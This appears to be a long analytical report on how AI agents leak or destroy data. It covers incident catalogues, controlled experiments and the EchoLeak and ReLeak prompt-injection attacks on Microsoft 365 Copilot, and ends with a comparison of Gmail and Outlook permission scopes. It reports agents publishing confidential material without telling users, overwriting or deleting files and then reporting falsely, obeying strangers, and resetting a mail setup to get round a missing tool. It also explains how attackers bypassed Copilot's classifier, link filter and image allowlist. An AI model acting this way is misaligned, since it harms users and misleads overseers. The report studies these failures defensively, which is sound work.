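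However, the limit would have to cover every credential the agent can use on the developer's machine, including personal logins, as with the token at PocketOS. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a ban on public repositories in the company's account would have missed most of the leak. Automated scanners are a poor substitute because they search text for secrets and cannot read screenshots. GitHub could also remove the reason to use public repositories by offering a private way to attach images from the command line.

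### Cyberhaven's hundred publishing tasks

Glow's count does not show how often agents leak data, because nobody knows how many agents met the same obstacle and handled it safely. An experiment by Cyberhaven, a company that sells data protection, also counted the runs in which nothing leaked. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the researchers built a simulated company and told agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data, and the sensitive documents were marked confidential.

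Researchers tested AI agents running on five models, and the agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. The Taiwanese report *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (商傳媒, 2026) lists the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, leaked information in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two did so in 30 of 40. In 16 of the open-weight runs, the agent published entire confidential files.

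The agents often recognised that material was confidential and disclosed it anyway. 商傳媒 reports that the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality, whereas Business Quarter mentions only the markings on the documents. Breaking a direct instruction is a worse failure than missing the significance of a label.

Cyberhaven also programmed the simulated user to tell agents to use their own judgement when they asked for permission. A real user might have refused, so this choice could have raised the number of leaking runs, but it cannot account for most of them. In 69 of the 87 leaking runs, the agent never mentioned the relevant material to the user, so the user could have made an informed refusal in at most 18. In 54 runs, the agent published before the user had replied.

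An automated system classified the results, and people checked 29 runs. They confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the system's classification in 26. The finding that confidential information became public therefore looks sound, though the finer categories seem slightly less reliable.

The 87% figure is a very poor estimate of how often agents leak data in ordinary use. Cyberhaven tested only one task at one simulated company, and the task gave an agent access to secrets and instructions to publish. Cyberhaven (2026) had also launched a product for controlling agents' use of data on 5 November, the same month the press reported the test. The company did not include this product in the experiment, so the results are not evidence that it works.

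Researchers with no such product to sell have found similar failures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran three agents through 12 realistic tasks without an attacker, in areas such as customer support and office work. No agent was fully correct and fully safe in every task, though a single slip was enough to fail this standard. In CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated office tasks by Wenjie Fu and colleagues, an agent revealed its company's negotiating tactics to a vendor, according to LeadDev. UKP Lab, a German research group, found large differences between models in a benchmark. GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model tested that combined low leakage with good work.

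In Cyberhaven's task, either restriction on access could have helped. An agent that could read only material cleared for publication would have had no secrets to disclose, but somebody would have had to clear the material first, and some of the performance figures it needed might have been in the board papers. If publishing had required separate permission, the agent could have read everything and written the report, and a person would have decided whether to release it. Business Quarter also notes that an agent may need confidential records for an internal analysis without needing the right to publish.

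A filter that blocks confidential files from leaving the company would not adequately replace that person, because the agents also copied facts from those files into the new report. The person would have to read the report itself, since the agents in Cyberhaven's test usually did not mention the confidential material when they had the chance.

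## What collections of incident reports show

Researchers have gathered hundreds of reports of agents losing or exposing data and sorted them by harm and cause. These collections can show whether a famous case is typical and which mistakes recur across products. Readers can easily mistake percentages from these collections for the chance that an agent will fail.

### 290 reports of misused file access

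*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) come from public issue pages on GitHub, where users post problems with a program. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

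Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent. The other 83 are weaknesses, flaws that nobody has shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its output themselves.

The findings on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table leaves out reports that do not give the relevant fact, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

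| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote data 44%, deleted it 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm fell | Inside the project folder 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets kept elsewhere 13% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
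| Whether the user could recover | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

Agents in this sample overwrote data slightly more often than they deleted it, although the best-known cases are deletions. Some replaced working code with placeholders or cut files to zero bytes. Removing an agent's permission to delete would not prevent this kind of loss.

Confining agents to the project folder could have prevented at most the 42% of cases in which the harm reached beyond it. In the other 58%, the harm was to files inside the folder, where the agent was supposed to work, and a version history would be more useful than confinement. Confinement also hinders ordinary work, which often needs files elsewhere, such as the user's settings.

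Claude's confession to Baude was unusual. In most cases the agent continued without noticing its mistake, and one wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A user who relied on agents to report their own mistakes would have missed most of these incidents.

The true share of unnoticed harm could be much higher than 8%, and the share of users who noticed harm at once could be lower than 83%, because users who never notice harm have nothing to report. The cases in which the user remained unaware came from security researchers and typically involve silent theft of credentials. The 40% figure for permanent loss is probably too high, because someone who restores a file in a minute has less reason to post about it. Demonstrated attacks make up almost a quarter of the 207 reports, so the table mixes damage that happened with damage that an attacker could have done.

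### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause. They found the model at fault in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The numbers add up to more than 290 because many reports have several causes.

The model's most common fault, found in 130 reports, was doing something other than what the user wanted. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code. In 56 reports the model did not follow an explicit instruction, and in 21 it followed instructions that an attacker had planted.

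In 28 reports, the harness had lost the user's instruction during compaction. The incident with Summer Yue's inbox was therefore not isolated, and the problem in Chen's experiments also occurs in practice. Some of the 28 reports probably guess at the cause, since users can more easily see that an agent has forgotten a rule than find out what the summary left out. The researchers point out that a better model alone cannot solve this problem, because the instruction is no longer in its context.

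The harness failures are the most direct evidence on whether limits outside the model work. In 77 reports, the harness's rules covered its built-in tools but not terminal commands. If the harness blocked its reading tool from opening a file, for example, the agent could still print the file in the terminal. Some harnesses filter terminal commands to prevent this, but 52 reports describe filters that checked a command's wording rather than its effect. A filter that blocks the usual delete command would not stop a short Python program from deleting the same file.

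Another 41 reports involve sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left too much exposed inside them. Users may also remove limits that are too strict. One Cursor user turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. When users contributed to an incident, it was usually by loosening a safeguard in this way. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without review.

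These counts are not good evidence that harnesses are more to blame than models. People who post on a harness's issue page are likely to complain about the harness, and the sample includes 83 flaws that had caused no known damage. The counts also include a harness as a cause, alongside the model, when it fails to stop the model's mistake. The 77 reports do show that limiting one tool does little if the agent can do the same thing with another. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for complete mediation, and it favours limits in the operating system or the mail service, which apply whichever tool the agent uses. The researchers drew a similar conclusion and built a file system, YoloFS, to enforce such limits.

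### 547 failures of coding assistants

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched more widely, collecting 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures. This left 789, of which human reviewers confirmed 547. Data loss occurred in 170 of these (31%) and a security breach in 101 (18.5%). The most common consequence was damage to a working system, in 411. One failure can have several consequences, so these groups overlap.

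The 31% is consistent with the larger shares for overwriting and deletion in the 290-report study. Zhong and colleagues collected only reports about files, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas included any harm that a coding assistant did during ordinary work. In one of their cases, a developer received a $2,400 bill after an agent set up an expensive cloud database for 35 MB of data.

Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because most complaints there concerned the surrounding software, not the model. Their sample therefore leans towards model failures, while the 290 reports include many flaws in the surrounding software. They tried to separate the two causes in 15 incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software, but 15 incidents are too few to show which cause is more common. The studies are also not fully independent, since both draw heavily on GitHub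 complaints about Claude Code and may include some of the same incidents.

Al Hasan and Biswas tagged 89 of the 547 failures as "contextual forgetting", a category relevant to compaction, in which the agent lost track of the state of the work or of rules set earlier in the session. These failures fell from 22 in September 2025 to 7 in December, although total failures in December were close to their August peak. Longer working texts may explain the fall, but the researchers could not check because the reports do not consistently name the model version. Yue's agent lost her instruction two months later, so the problem had not gone away.

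### Harm that happened and harm that could happen

The collections so far consist mostly of users' complaints. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also draws on security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source up to 5 September 2026, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records. Each record must have a source and a quotation that supports it.

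The registry separates realised harm, where a person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as realised harm. EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, counts as demonstrated capability because nobody has documented harm to a customer. The registry also records how each event became public.

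| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Accidental failure, no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field events and accidental failures, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. Much of this difference comes from how incidents and flaws become public. An accident usually becomes public because something broke, while researchers often publish a flaw after the software's maker has had a chance to fix it. Some of the disclosed flaws might have caused harm if researchers had not found them, and attackers may have used others without anyone noticing, so the low figure doesn't show that the flaws were harmless.

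*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar divide in a separate catalogue of 199 incidents where an agent's own action caused harm or achieved an attacker's aim. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 88 involved an attacker, while 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had none. Data loss was the most common harm among those 72, with 32 cases, compared with 10 cases of data disclosure.

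Whether accidents account for most of the known harm depends on the catalogue. The registry has 81 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted and harm was realised, and 44 of those were attacks in the field. Wang, Alam and colleagues put 10 attack campaigns in a separate group, but even if those were added to their count, attackers would be involved in only 20 of 82 cases. The catalogues have different rules for what to include, and both may undercount attacks, since data theft can go unnoticed. Accidents make up a large part of the known harm in both, so defences that only look for malicious text would miss a great deal of it.

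These collections repeat errors from their sources. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 records against the most detailed account they could find and had to correct 76, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records conflicted with their sources, including the one about the deleted Swedish television season. Kumar and colleagues caution that a quotation proves only that someone made a claim. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collected and how they labelled it.

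The registry contains little evidence on whether narrower access would have prevented the harm. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguards performed, and the agent's tool access is unknown in every record. Wang, Alam and colleagues provide more evidence, attributing 21 of their 72 real-world incidents to unchecked authority, meaning that the agent could take a high-impact action without a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. They attribute another 23 to the agent acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or recipient. However, two language models assigned these labels from summaries of the reports, with a third settling disagreements, and a blind relabelling of all 72 incidents gave the same root cause for only 55.

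There is even less evidence about email. Only 15 of the 199 incidents involve personal assistants, compared with 67 for coding agents. Findings about files may apply to email when the mechanism is the same, such as when an agent loses an instruction during context compaction. The percentages are less likely to apply, because a mail service has its own permission scopes and trash folder, while a coding agent can often use the terminal.

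### The missing denominator

These collections can't be used to calculate how often agents fail, because they leave out uneventful runs and so don't show how many times people used the agents.

Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Codex in 61, but this does not show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the failure rate depends on how much each product is used. If the 97 failures came from 100,000 sessions, the rate would be about one in a thousand, and if they came from 100 million, about one in a million. Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the 547 failures, and Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that tasks in which an agent changes things are riskier. That is plausible, but developers may also ask for bug fixes more often, and the researchers concede that their data cannot be used to calculate the chance of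 failure for any task.

Incident databases give an incomplete count of failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew 695 incidents from two public databases. One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The researchers also sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest resemble the sample, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it found. That estimate excludes incidents that were never entered in a database.

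Selective reporting can also distort the share of reports that involve real harm. Suppose two people each compile a catalogue, and 90% of reports from the field and 2% of reports from researchers describe real harm.

| | Field reports | Research reports | Cases of real harm | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue A | 100 | 100 | 90 + 2 = 92 | 46% |
| Catalogue B | 100 | 400 | 90 + 8 = 98 | 20% |

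Catalogue B has more cases of real harm than the first catalogue, but they make up a share of its entries less than half as large. The share is smaller because the compiler included more research, not because agents became safer.

The registry shows the same effect with real data. Harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. A single security research website supplied 75 of those records, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

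The mix of sources can even create apparent evidence that a safeguard works. Among the same 336 records, harm was real in 8% of those where the agent needed approval for a consequential action and in 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 approval records are disclosures or demonstrations, none of which caused real harm, while the other two both did. In the fully autonomous group, 33 of the 59 records are field events or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every group had the same mix of sources, the gap almost disappeared, with 41% for approval and 45% for full autonomy. The original gap is therefore not evidence that approval works, though two field cases are also far too few to show that it is useless.

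Controlled tests can show how often agents fail, because the total number of runs is known. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline tests and ran them with agents built on five current models. The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard that the report blamed. The higher rates apply only to jobs that contain such a hazard. Nobody knows how common these hazards are, but if one everyday job in 1,000 contained one, a 25% rate would mean one failure in 4,000 jobs.

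AI companies are better placed to count ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls that other firms' software made through Anthropic's models. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample covers only one company's models, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Most of the 8,000 may have been what the user wanted. To calculate a failure rate, Anthropic would also need to know which ones were mistakes, and often only the user can tell.

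## Researchers' tests on working assistants

Researchers can test assistants already on sale without waiting for them to fail. They can send an assistant an email, check whether it leaks private data or changes the mailbox, and count their attempts. Most of this work studies data theft by outsiders, which incident reports tend to miss.

### The three conditions for theft by email

Willison calls the three conditions for data theft (private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside) the "lethal trifecta". Suppose an assistant summarises a lawyer's mail every morning, and a stranger sends the lawyer an email telling the assistant to pass on the latest settlement offer. If the assistant can't read the offer, it can't pass it on. If it never reads strangers' mail, it doesn't receive the instruction. If it has no channel to the outside, it may obey and put the offer in the morning summary,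 but only the lawyer sees the summary.

Removing any one condition therefore prevents the theft, even if the model falls for every trick. This helps a designer who can't make the model reliable but can restrict what it can do. The conditions are less useful for preventing deletion. A stranger who wants to destroy the lawyer's mail needs an assistant that reads the stranger's email and has permission to delete, but no data has to leave. The conditions also don't cover accidents like Summer Yue's, which involved no stranger.

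The channel is the hardest of the three to recognise. Email is an obvious one, but loading a picture from a website can also send data out. A web address can contain text, and whoever runs the website sees every address that a browser requests from it. If an assistant displays a picture whose address includes the settlement offer, the website's owner receives the offer as soon as the browser tries to load the picture.

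### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Ravia (2025), the group's head, explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything.

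Copilot met all three conditions. It could search an employee's mailbox, files and chats, as well as the company's internal sites. Anyone could add text to the mailbox by sending an email. When the employee asked about a subject that the attacker's email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents, and the model followed the instructions in it. The channel for sending data out was a picture in Copilot's answer, which the employee's browser loaded automatically.

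Microsoft had tried to remove two of the conditions. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, to keep attackers' instructions away from the model. To close the channel, software removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and the Copilot web page let the browser load pictures only from approved sites. The researchers got past all three defences. The classifier did not recognise the email as an attack, the link remover missed some kinds of link, and one of the approved sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

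The failures of the link remover and the approved list complicate the argument that designers should rely on limits outside the model, since both are ordinary software. Like the label check that failed in Copilot Chat, they covered most but not all of the routes they were meant to block. The Teams service is also a good example of Hardy's confused deputy. The browser had no permission to contact the attacker's website, but the Teams service did, and it used that permission on the attacker's behalf. A list of approved sites can be bypassed if any site on it will contact unapproved sites on request.

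Ravia knew of no administrator setting or change in user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. A company could have reduced the amount of data at risk by letting Copilot read fewer files, but it couldn't have switched off the channel that carried data out, because that channel was unintended.

Ravia thinks the central fault was that text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". This is close to the rule of thumb David C cites, that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Aim Labs developed a product to catch such violations as they happen, so it had a commercial interest in the idea. The rule is sound, but a detector looks like a weak way to enforce it, because the attack had already got past one.

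No customer is known to have lost data. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so it is in a better position to know than the researchers, but it also has a reason to want that answer. The public record of the flaw, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), includes a June 2025 assessment in which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation but says that attackers could automate the attack. The record also has two severity scores, which measure how bad an attack could be, not how many took place. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US government's vulnerability database rates it 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, and the government score is based on neither assumption.

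### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and on 3 December 2026 the same team disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), all three start as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary work question. The table compares how the data got out.

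| Attack | Channel to the outside | What made the outside connection | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A picture in Copilot's answer | A Microsoft Teams service | By June 2025 |
| ReLeak, images | A picture in Copilot's answer | Microsoft's Bing service | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | A link in a document that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of the document | 11 November 2026 |
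| ReLeak, code | A program that Copilot ran | The sandbox in which the program ran | 17 September 2026 |

None of the four attacks used a permission to send email, so withholding that permission from the assistant would not have protected a company. The data left through features that people don't usually think of as ways to send data. In three of the attacks, one of Microsoft's own services made the outside connection. In the fourth, the researchers got around a restriction that should have kept the sandbox off the network entirely. Microsoft rated that flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

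Faisal observes that each ability Copilot gained, such as showing images, writing files and running code, became another way for data to leave. Fixing one route also does not close similar ones. In June 2026 Microsoft had fixed a different Copilot flaw, which required the victim to click a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to look for unusual connections to Bing's image service, and later that summer Cato reported a flaw that used Bing to fetch images. It is unclear whether the two flaws had the same cause.

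Microsoft (2025) describes defences that include "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods", meaning fixed rules that always stop certain ways of getting data out. These rules are useful, but they can't stop undiscovered methods, and every new feature may introduce one. In its guidance to developers, Microsoft accepts that some attacks will succeed and recommends isolating untrusted content so that it can't influence the system's plans. Such designs separate the three conditions, and researchers have tested several of them in controlled experiments.

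Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. On the second condition the verdict looks fair, because Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks, more than a year after EchoLeak, though Cato sells security products and is likely to take a gloomy view. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the image flaw stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft fixed the code flaw first, at least 28 days after the report. It made all the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Cato knows of no customer whose data was stolen this way.

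### Sixty-three email applications

Copilot attracts a great deal of attention from researchers. To find out whether it is unusual, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested 63 email applications that use language models. The attacker in their study knows only the victim's email address and can only send email, with no access to the victim's device or password, or to the instructions that the user and the developer give the agent. An attack succeeds if the agent does something the attacker wants, such as sending private content or deleting messages.

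The researchers began with controlled trials on four frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Generic attacks from earlier research succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. The researchers then tried attacks designed for email agents, which mislead the agent about the state of the mailbox. These succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.54%.

The researchers next ran 870 tests on the applications themselves, covering six models and ten email services. Because they couldn't see inside the commercial products, they judged success by what each application visibly did. They hijacked all 63 applications, needing fewer than two attempts on average for the first success. This shows that none of the applications had a reliable defence, though not that every malicious email works on every application.

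The low success rates of generic attacks could easily mislead a developer, because an attacker can send as many emails as the spam filter lets through. If each email had an 8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 30 emails would succeed about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an email that fails once will often fail again, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a defence that usually works is much less useful against someone who can keep trying than against an occasional accident.

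Wu and colleagues note that an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. This supports the case for graded access, but one of their four categories of harm, deceptive output, requires almost no permissions. In this category, a hijacked agent gives the user a false answer. An agent that can only read mail could still tell an accountant that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the accountant, who is authorized to make payments, would then send the money to the wrong account.

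Most of the general-purpose defences the researchers tried did not stop their attacks. Some defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's task reduced the success rate. A simple extra step, which no existing application included, blocked the attack. In this step, the software checks the real state of the mailbox before the agent acts on a claim about it.

The check works because the answer comes from the mail service, where the attacker can't write it. This also limits the check to information the mail service has, such as the state of a mailbox. It can't confirm whether a colleague really wants a copy of a contract, so it is a good remedy for this attack but only a partial one for prompt injection in general.

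The researchers informed 67 vendors, of which 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four frameworks. The disclosures led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The other 45 vendors may have disagreed, still been investigating, or not answered. Some vendors acknowledge such problems but can't fix them quickly. Willison wrote on his weblog that Google listed data theft by prompt injection among the "known issues" of its coding tool, Antigravity, so researchers who reported it would get no reward.

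### What an attack success rate measures

The email-specific attacks succeeded about ten times as often as the generic ones against the same unchanged products, so an attack success rate partly measures the attacker. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example with four more recent models. It used 30 simulated services with 914 tools in total, rather than working products. Every scenario began with a harmless request that the agent could have completed safely. The researchers compared three automated methods of finding scenarios in which the agent would do harm anyway: two earlier ones, TRACE and STAC, and their own. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each model.

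| Model behind the agent | Harmful with TRACE | Harmful with STAC | Harmful with X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% |

The same four agents appear seven times as dangerous under one method as under another. These percentages do not show how often the agents would fail in daily use, because all three methods search for failures, and a better search finds more of them. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 did the least harm under every method, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Jung and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 to design the scenarios and simulate the services, which may have affected its score. They also ran each configuration only once.

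The researchers give an example in which a user asks an agent to email this week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, lists the files, exports the report and sends it. It has permission for all five steps, yet the result is that an internal report leaves the company. Software that checked each step separately would allow all five. Removing the agent's permission to send email would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer complete the user's task.

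The risk also depends on how often people meet the hazard, as it does for the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt as tests. Suppose that 74% of emails of the kind Wu and colleagues designed succeed. If one mailbox in 10,000 received such an email in a given year, about one in 13,500 would be successfully attacked. If every mailbox received one, about three-quarters would be. Tests on products measure only the 74% success rate, and only for skilled attackers targeting the products of the time.

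The incident registry lists few known victims, which suggests that the present risk is closer to the first figure than the second. But attempts can rise quickly once an attack is easy to automate, even if the assistants do not change.

### Agents that took orders from strangers

An attacker may not need to hide anything in an email. Around February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, the program Summer Yue had used, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

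Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it by email or on the chat service Discord. The agents managed their own email accounts, and each ran on a separate virtual machine, not on anyone's personal computer. They could use their machines' command lines without restriction and change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

The study could not produce a success rate because the participants improvised and followed up whatever looked promising. Instead, Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure that they consider representative. They argue that a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, which is right if the aim is to show that a failure is possible. They also describe unsuccessful attempts to make the agents fail, including one in which an agent refused to help forge the sender of an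 email, so the agents did not simply obey everyone.

In one case, an agent handed over 124 email records on the instructions of a person who was not its owner. The untrusted text was an ordinary request from somebody with no right to make it. An access token would not have prevented this, because it identifies the agent to the mail service, and the agent was allowed to read the mail. The mail service cannot check on whose behalf the agent is reading it.

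The harness could still have enforced a limit, because it receives each message and can check which account sent it. It could offer the mail tools only in conversations with the owner, so the agent couldn't fetch email records for a stranger. This would apply David C's rule of thumb to people as well as to text. The check would have to use the account, not the display name, since in another of the eleven cases somebody posed as an agent's owner.

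Another agent refused when someone other than its owner asked for an identity number that appeared in an email. When the same person asked it to forward the email, it did so with the number still included. The refusal evidently depended on how the person worded the request, although either request would have disclosed the number. Some of the harness filters in the collection of 290 file-access reports had a similar fault, because they checked the wording of a command and not its effect. A rule allowing this agent to forward mail only to its owner would have blocked the disclosure without any need to judge what the email contained.

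### The missing delete tool

A third case from the same study complicates the advice to withhold dangerous tools. In a conflict over keeping information confidential, an agent tried to delete a single email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its entire mail setup. The agent could then no longer use email, and the message remained on the mail server. Shapira and colleagues add that the agent had not properly verified that the sensitive information was gone.

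The lack of a deletion tool preserved the email, which would have been better than deletion if the owner had needed it. But the secret was no safer than before, and the agent, unable to delete a single email, had taken a more drastic step that left it without working mail.

This agent was arguably never really restricted. It had no delete tool, but it had an unrestricted command line and control over its own mail program. The same thing happened in the 77 file-access reports where a harness restricted its built-in tools but left the terminal open. The agent could not have reset anything if the mail settings had been somewhere it could not change them. On this view, the case counts only against partial restrictions and supports thorough ones.

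That reply is mostly right, though it leaves open what the agent should do once every route is closed. Ideally it would tell its owner that it can't delete the email and ask for help. The agents in the study often did ask for instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. But Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back. A harness can help by refusing explicitly, with a message that deletion requires the owner's approval, which gives the agent a legitimate next step. An agent that just finds no delete tool may treat this as a technical obstacle and look for a way around it. The model could ignore the message too, so the settings would still need protection.

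Adding a delete tool would have created another risk, because these agents also took instructions from people who did not own them, and one of those people could have used the tool to destroy the owner's mail. A tool that only moves messages to the trash would have been a better compromise. The agent could have dealt with the one email without changing its mail setup, and the owner could have reversed a mistake. However, the secret would have remained readable in the trash until the owner deleted it for good.

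## The permissions that mail, file and agent software offers

Many of the remedies so far assume that a user can give an agent one permission and withhold another, such as letting it move mail to the trash but not send it. Gmail, Google Drive and Microsoft 365 all separate permissions to some extent, but some permissions an email agent needs are missing. The programs that connect agents to services also often don't check who is using them.

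### Mail permissions in Gmail and Outlook

Google publishes a list of the scopes that a program can request for Gmail. Microsoft publishes a similar list for Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to access Outlook mail, OneDrive files and other Microsoft 365 data.

| Can a user grant this? | Gmail | Outlook, through Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and subjects but not the text | Yes | Yes |
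| Read mail without changing or sending it | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail without reading it | Yes | Yes |
| Write drafts without sending | No | Yes, but the same permission allows deletion |
| Move mail to the trash without sending | No | Yes |
| Move mail to the trash without deleting it for good | Yes | No |
| Reach one mail folder only | No | No |

In Gmail, the gmail.compose scope lets a program both write drafts and send mail, and no scope covers drafts alone. Microsoft separates drafting from sending. Its Mail.ReadWrite permission lets a program create, read, update and delete mail, but sending requires a second permission, Mail.Send.

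Gmail restricts permanent deletion more tightly than Microsoft Graph does. Its gmail.modify scope lets a program read, write and send mail but not bypass the trash when deleting it. Only the full-access scope allows that, and Google tells developers to request that scope only if they need immediate permanent deletion. In Graph, Mail.ReadWrite is the narrowest permission Microsoft lists for ordinary deletion, and it also lists that permission for permanent deletion. Writing drafts requires the same permission, so a user who lets a program write drafts in Outlook also lets it delete mail permanently.

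That command moves the message to a hidden folder called Purges, which Outlook can't open. The system erases it after a set period unless the organisation has placed a hold on the mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) notes that the command doesn't ask for confirmation or report whether it worked. Microsoft (2025) released the command for general use in April 2025 to help developers move away from an older interface. Because it needs no permission of its own, programs that already had Mail.ReadWrite could start using it without asking their users for permission again.

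The assistant that tidies an inbox of 10,000 messages only needs to read mail and move it to the trash, but neither Gmail nor Outlook offers a permission limited to those two actions. The narrowest suitable scope in Gmail also allows sending, which an attacker who hijacked the assistant could use to leak the mail. Outlook's narrowest suitable permission also lets the assistant delete messages permanently, so it could destroy mail by mistake.

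Services can add more specific permissions later. In March, Microsoft's *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026) gave developers nine months' notice that, from 31 December 2026, a program will need an extra, administrator-approved permission to change the subject, text or recipients of an email that is not a draft. After that date, a program with only Mail.ReadWrite won't be able to edit the text of a received message, but it will still be able to delete the message permanently. Microsoft could require a separate permission for permanent deletion in the same way.

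A developer who connects an agent through older mail protocols gives up the distinctions in the table. Google's *The following scopes are categorised as "restricted"* puts any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the protocols behind many ordinary mail programs, under Gmail's full-access scope. Microsoft's IMAP permission likewise gives a program the same access to the mailbox as the user has.

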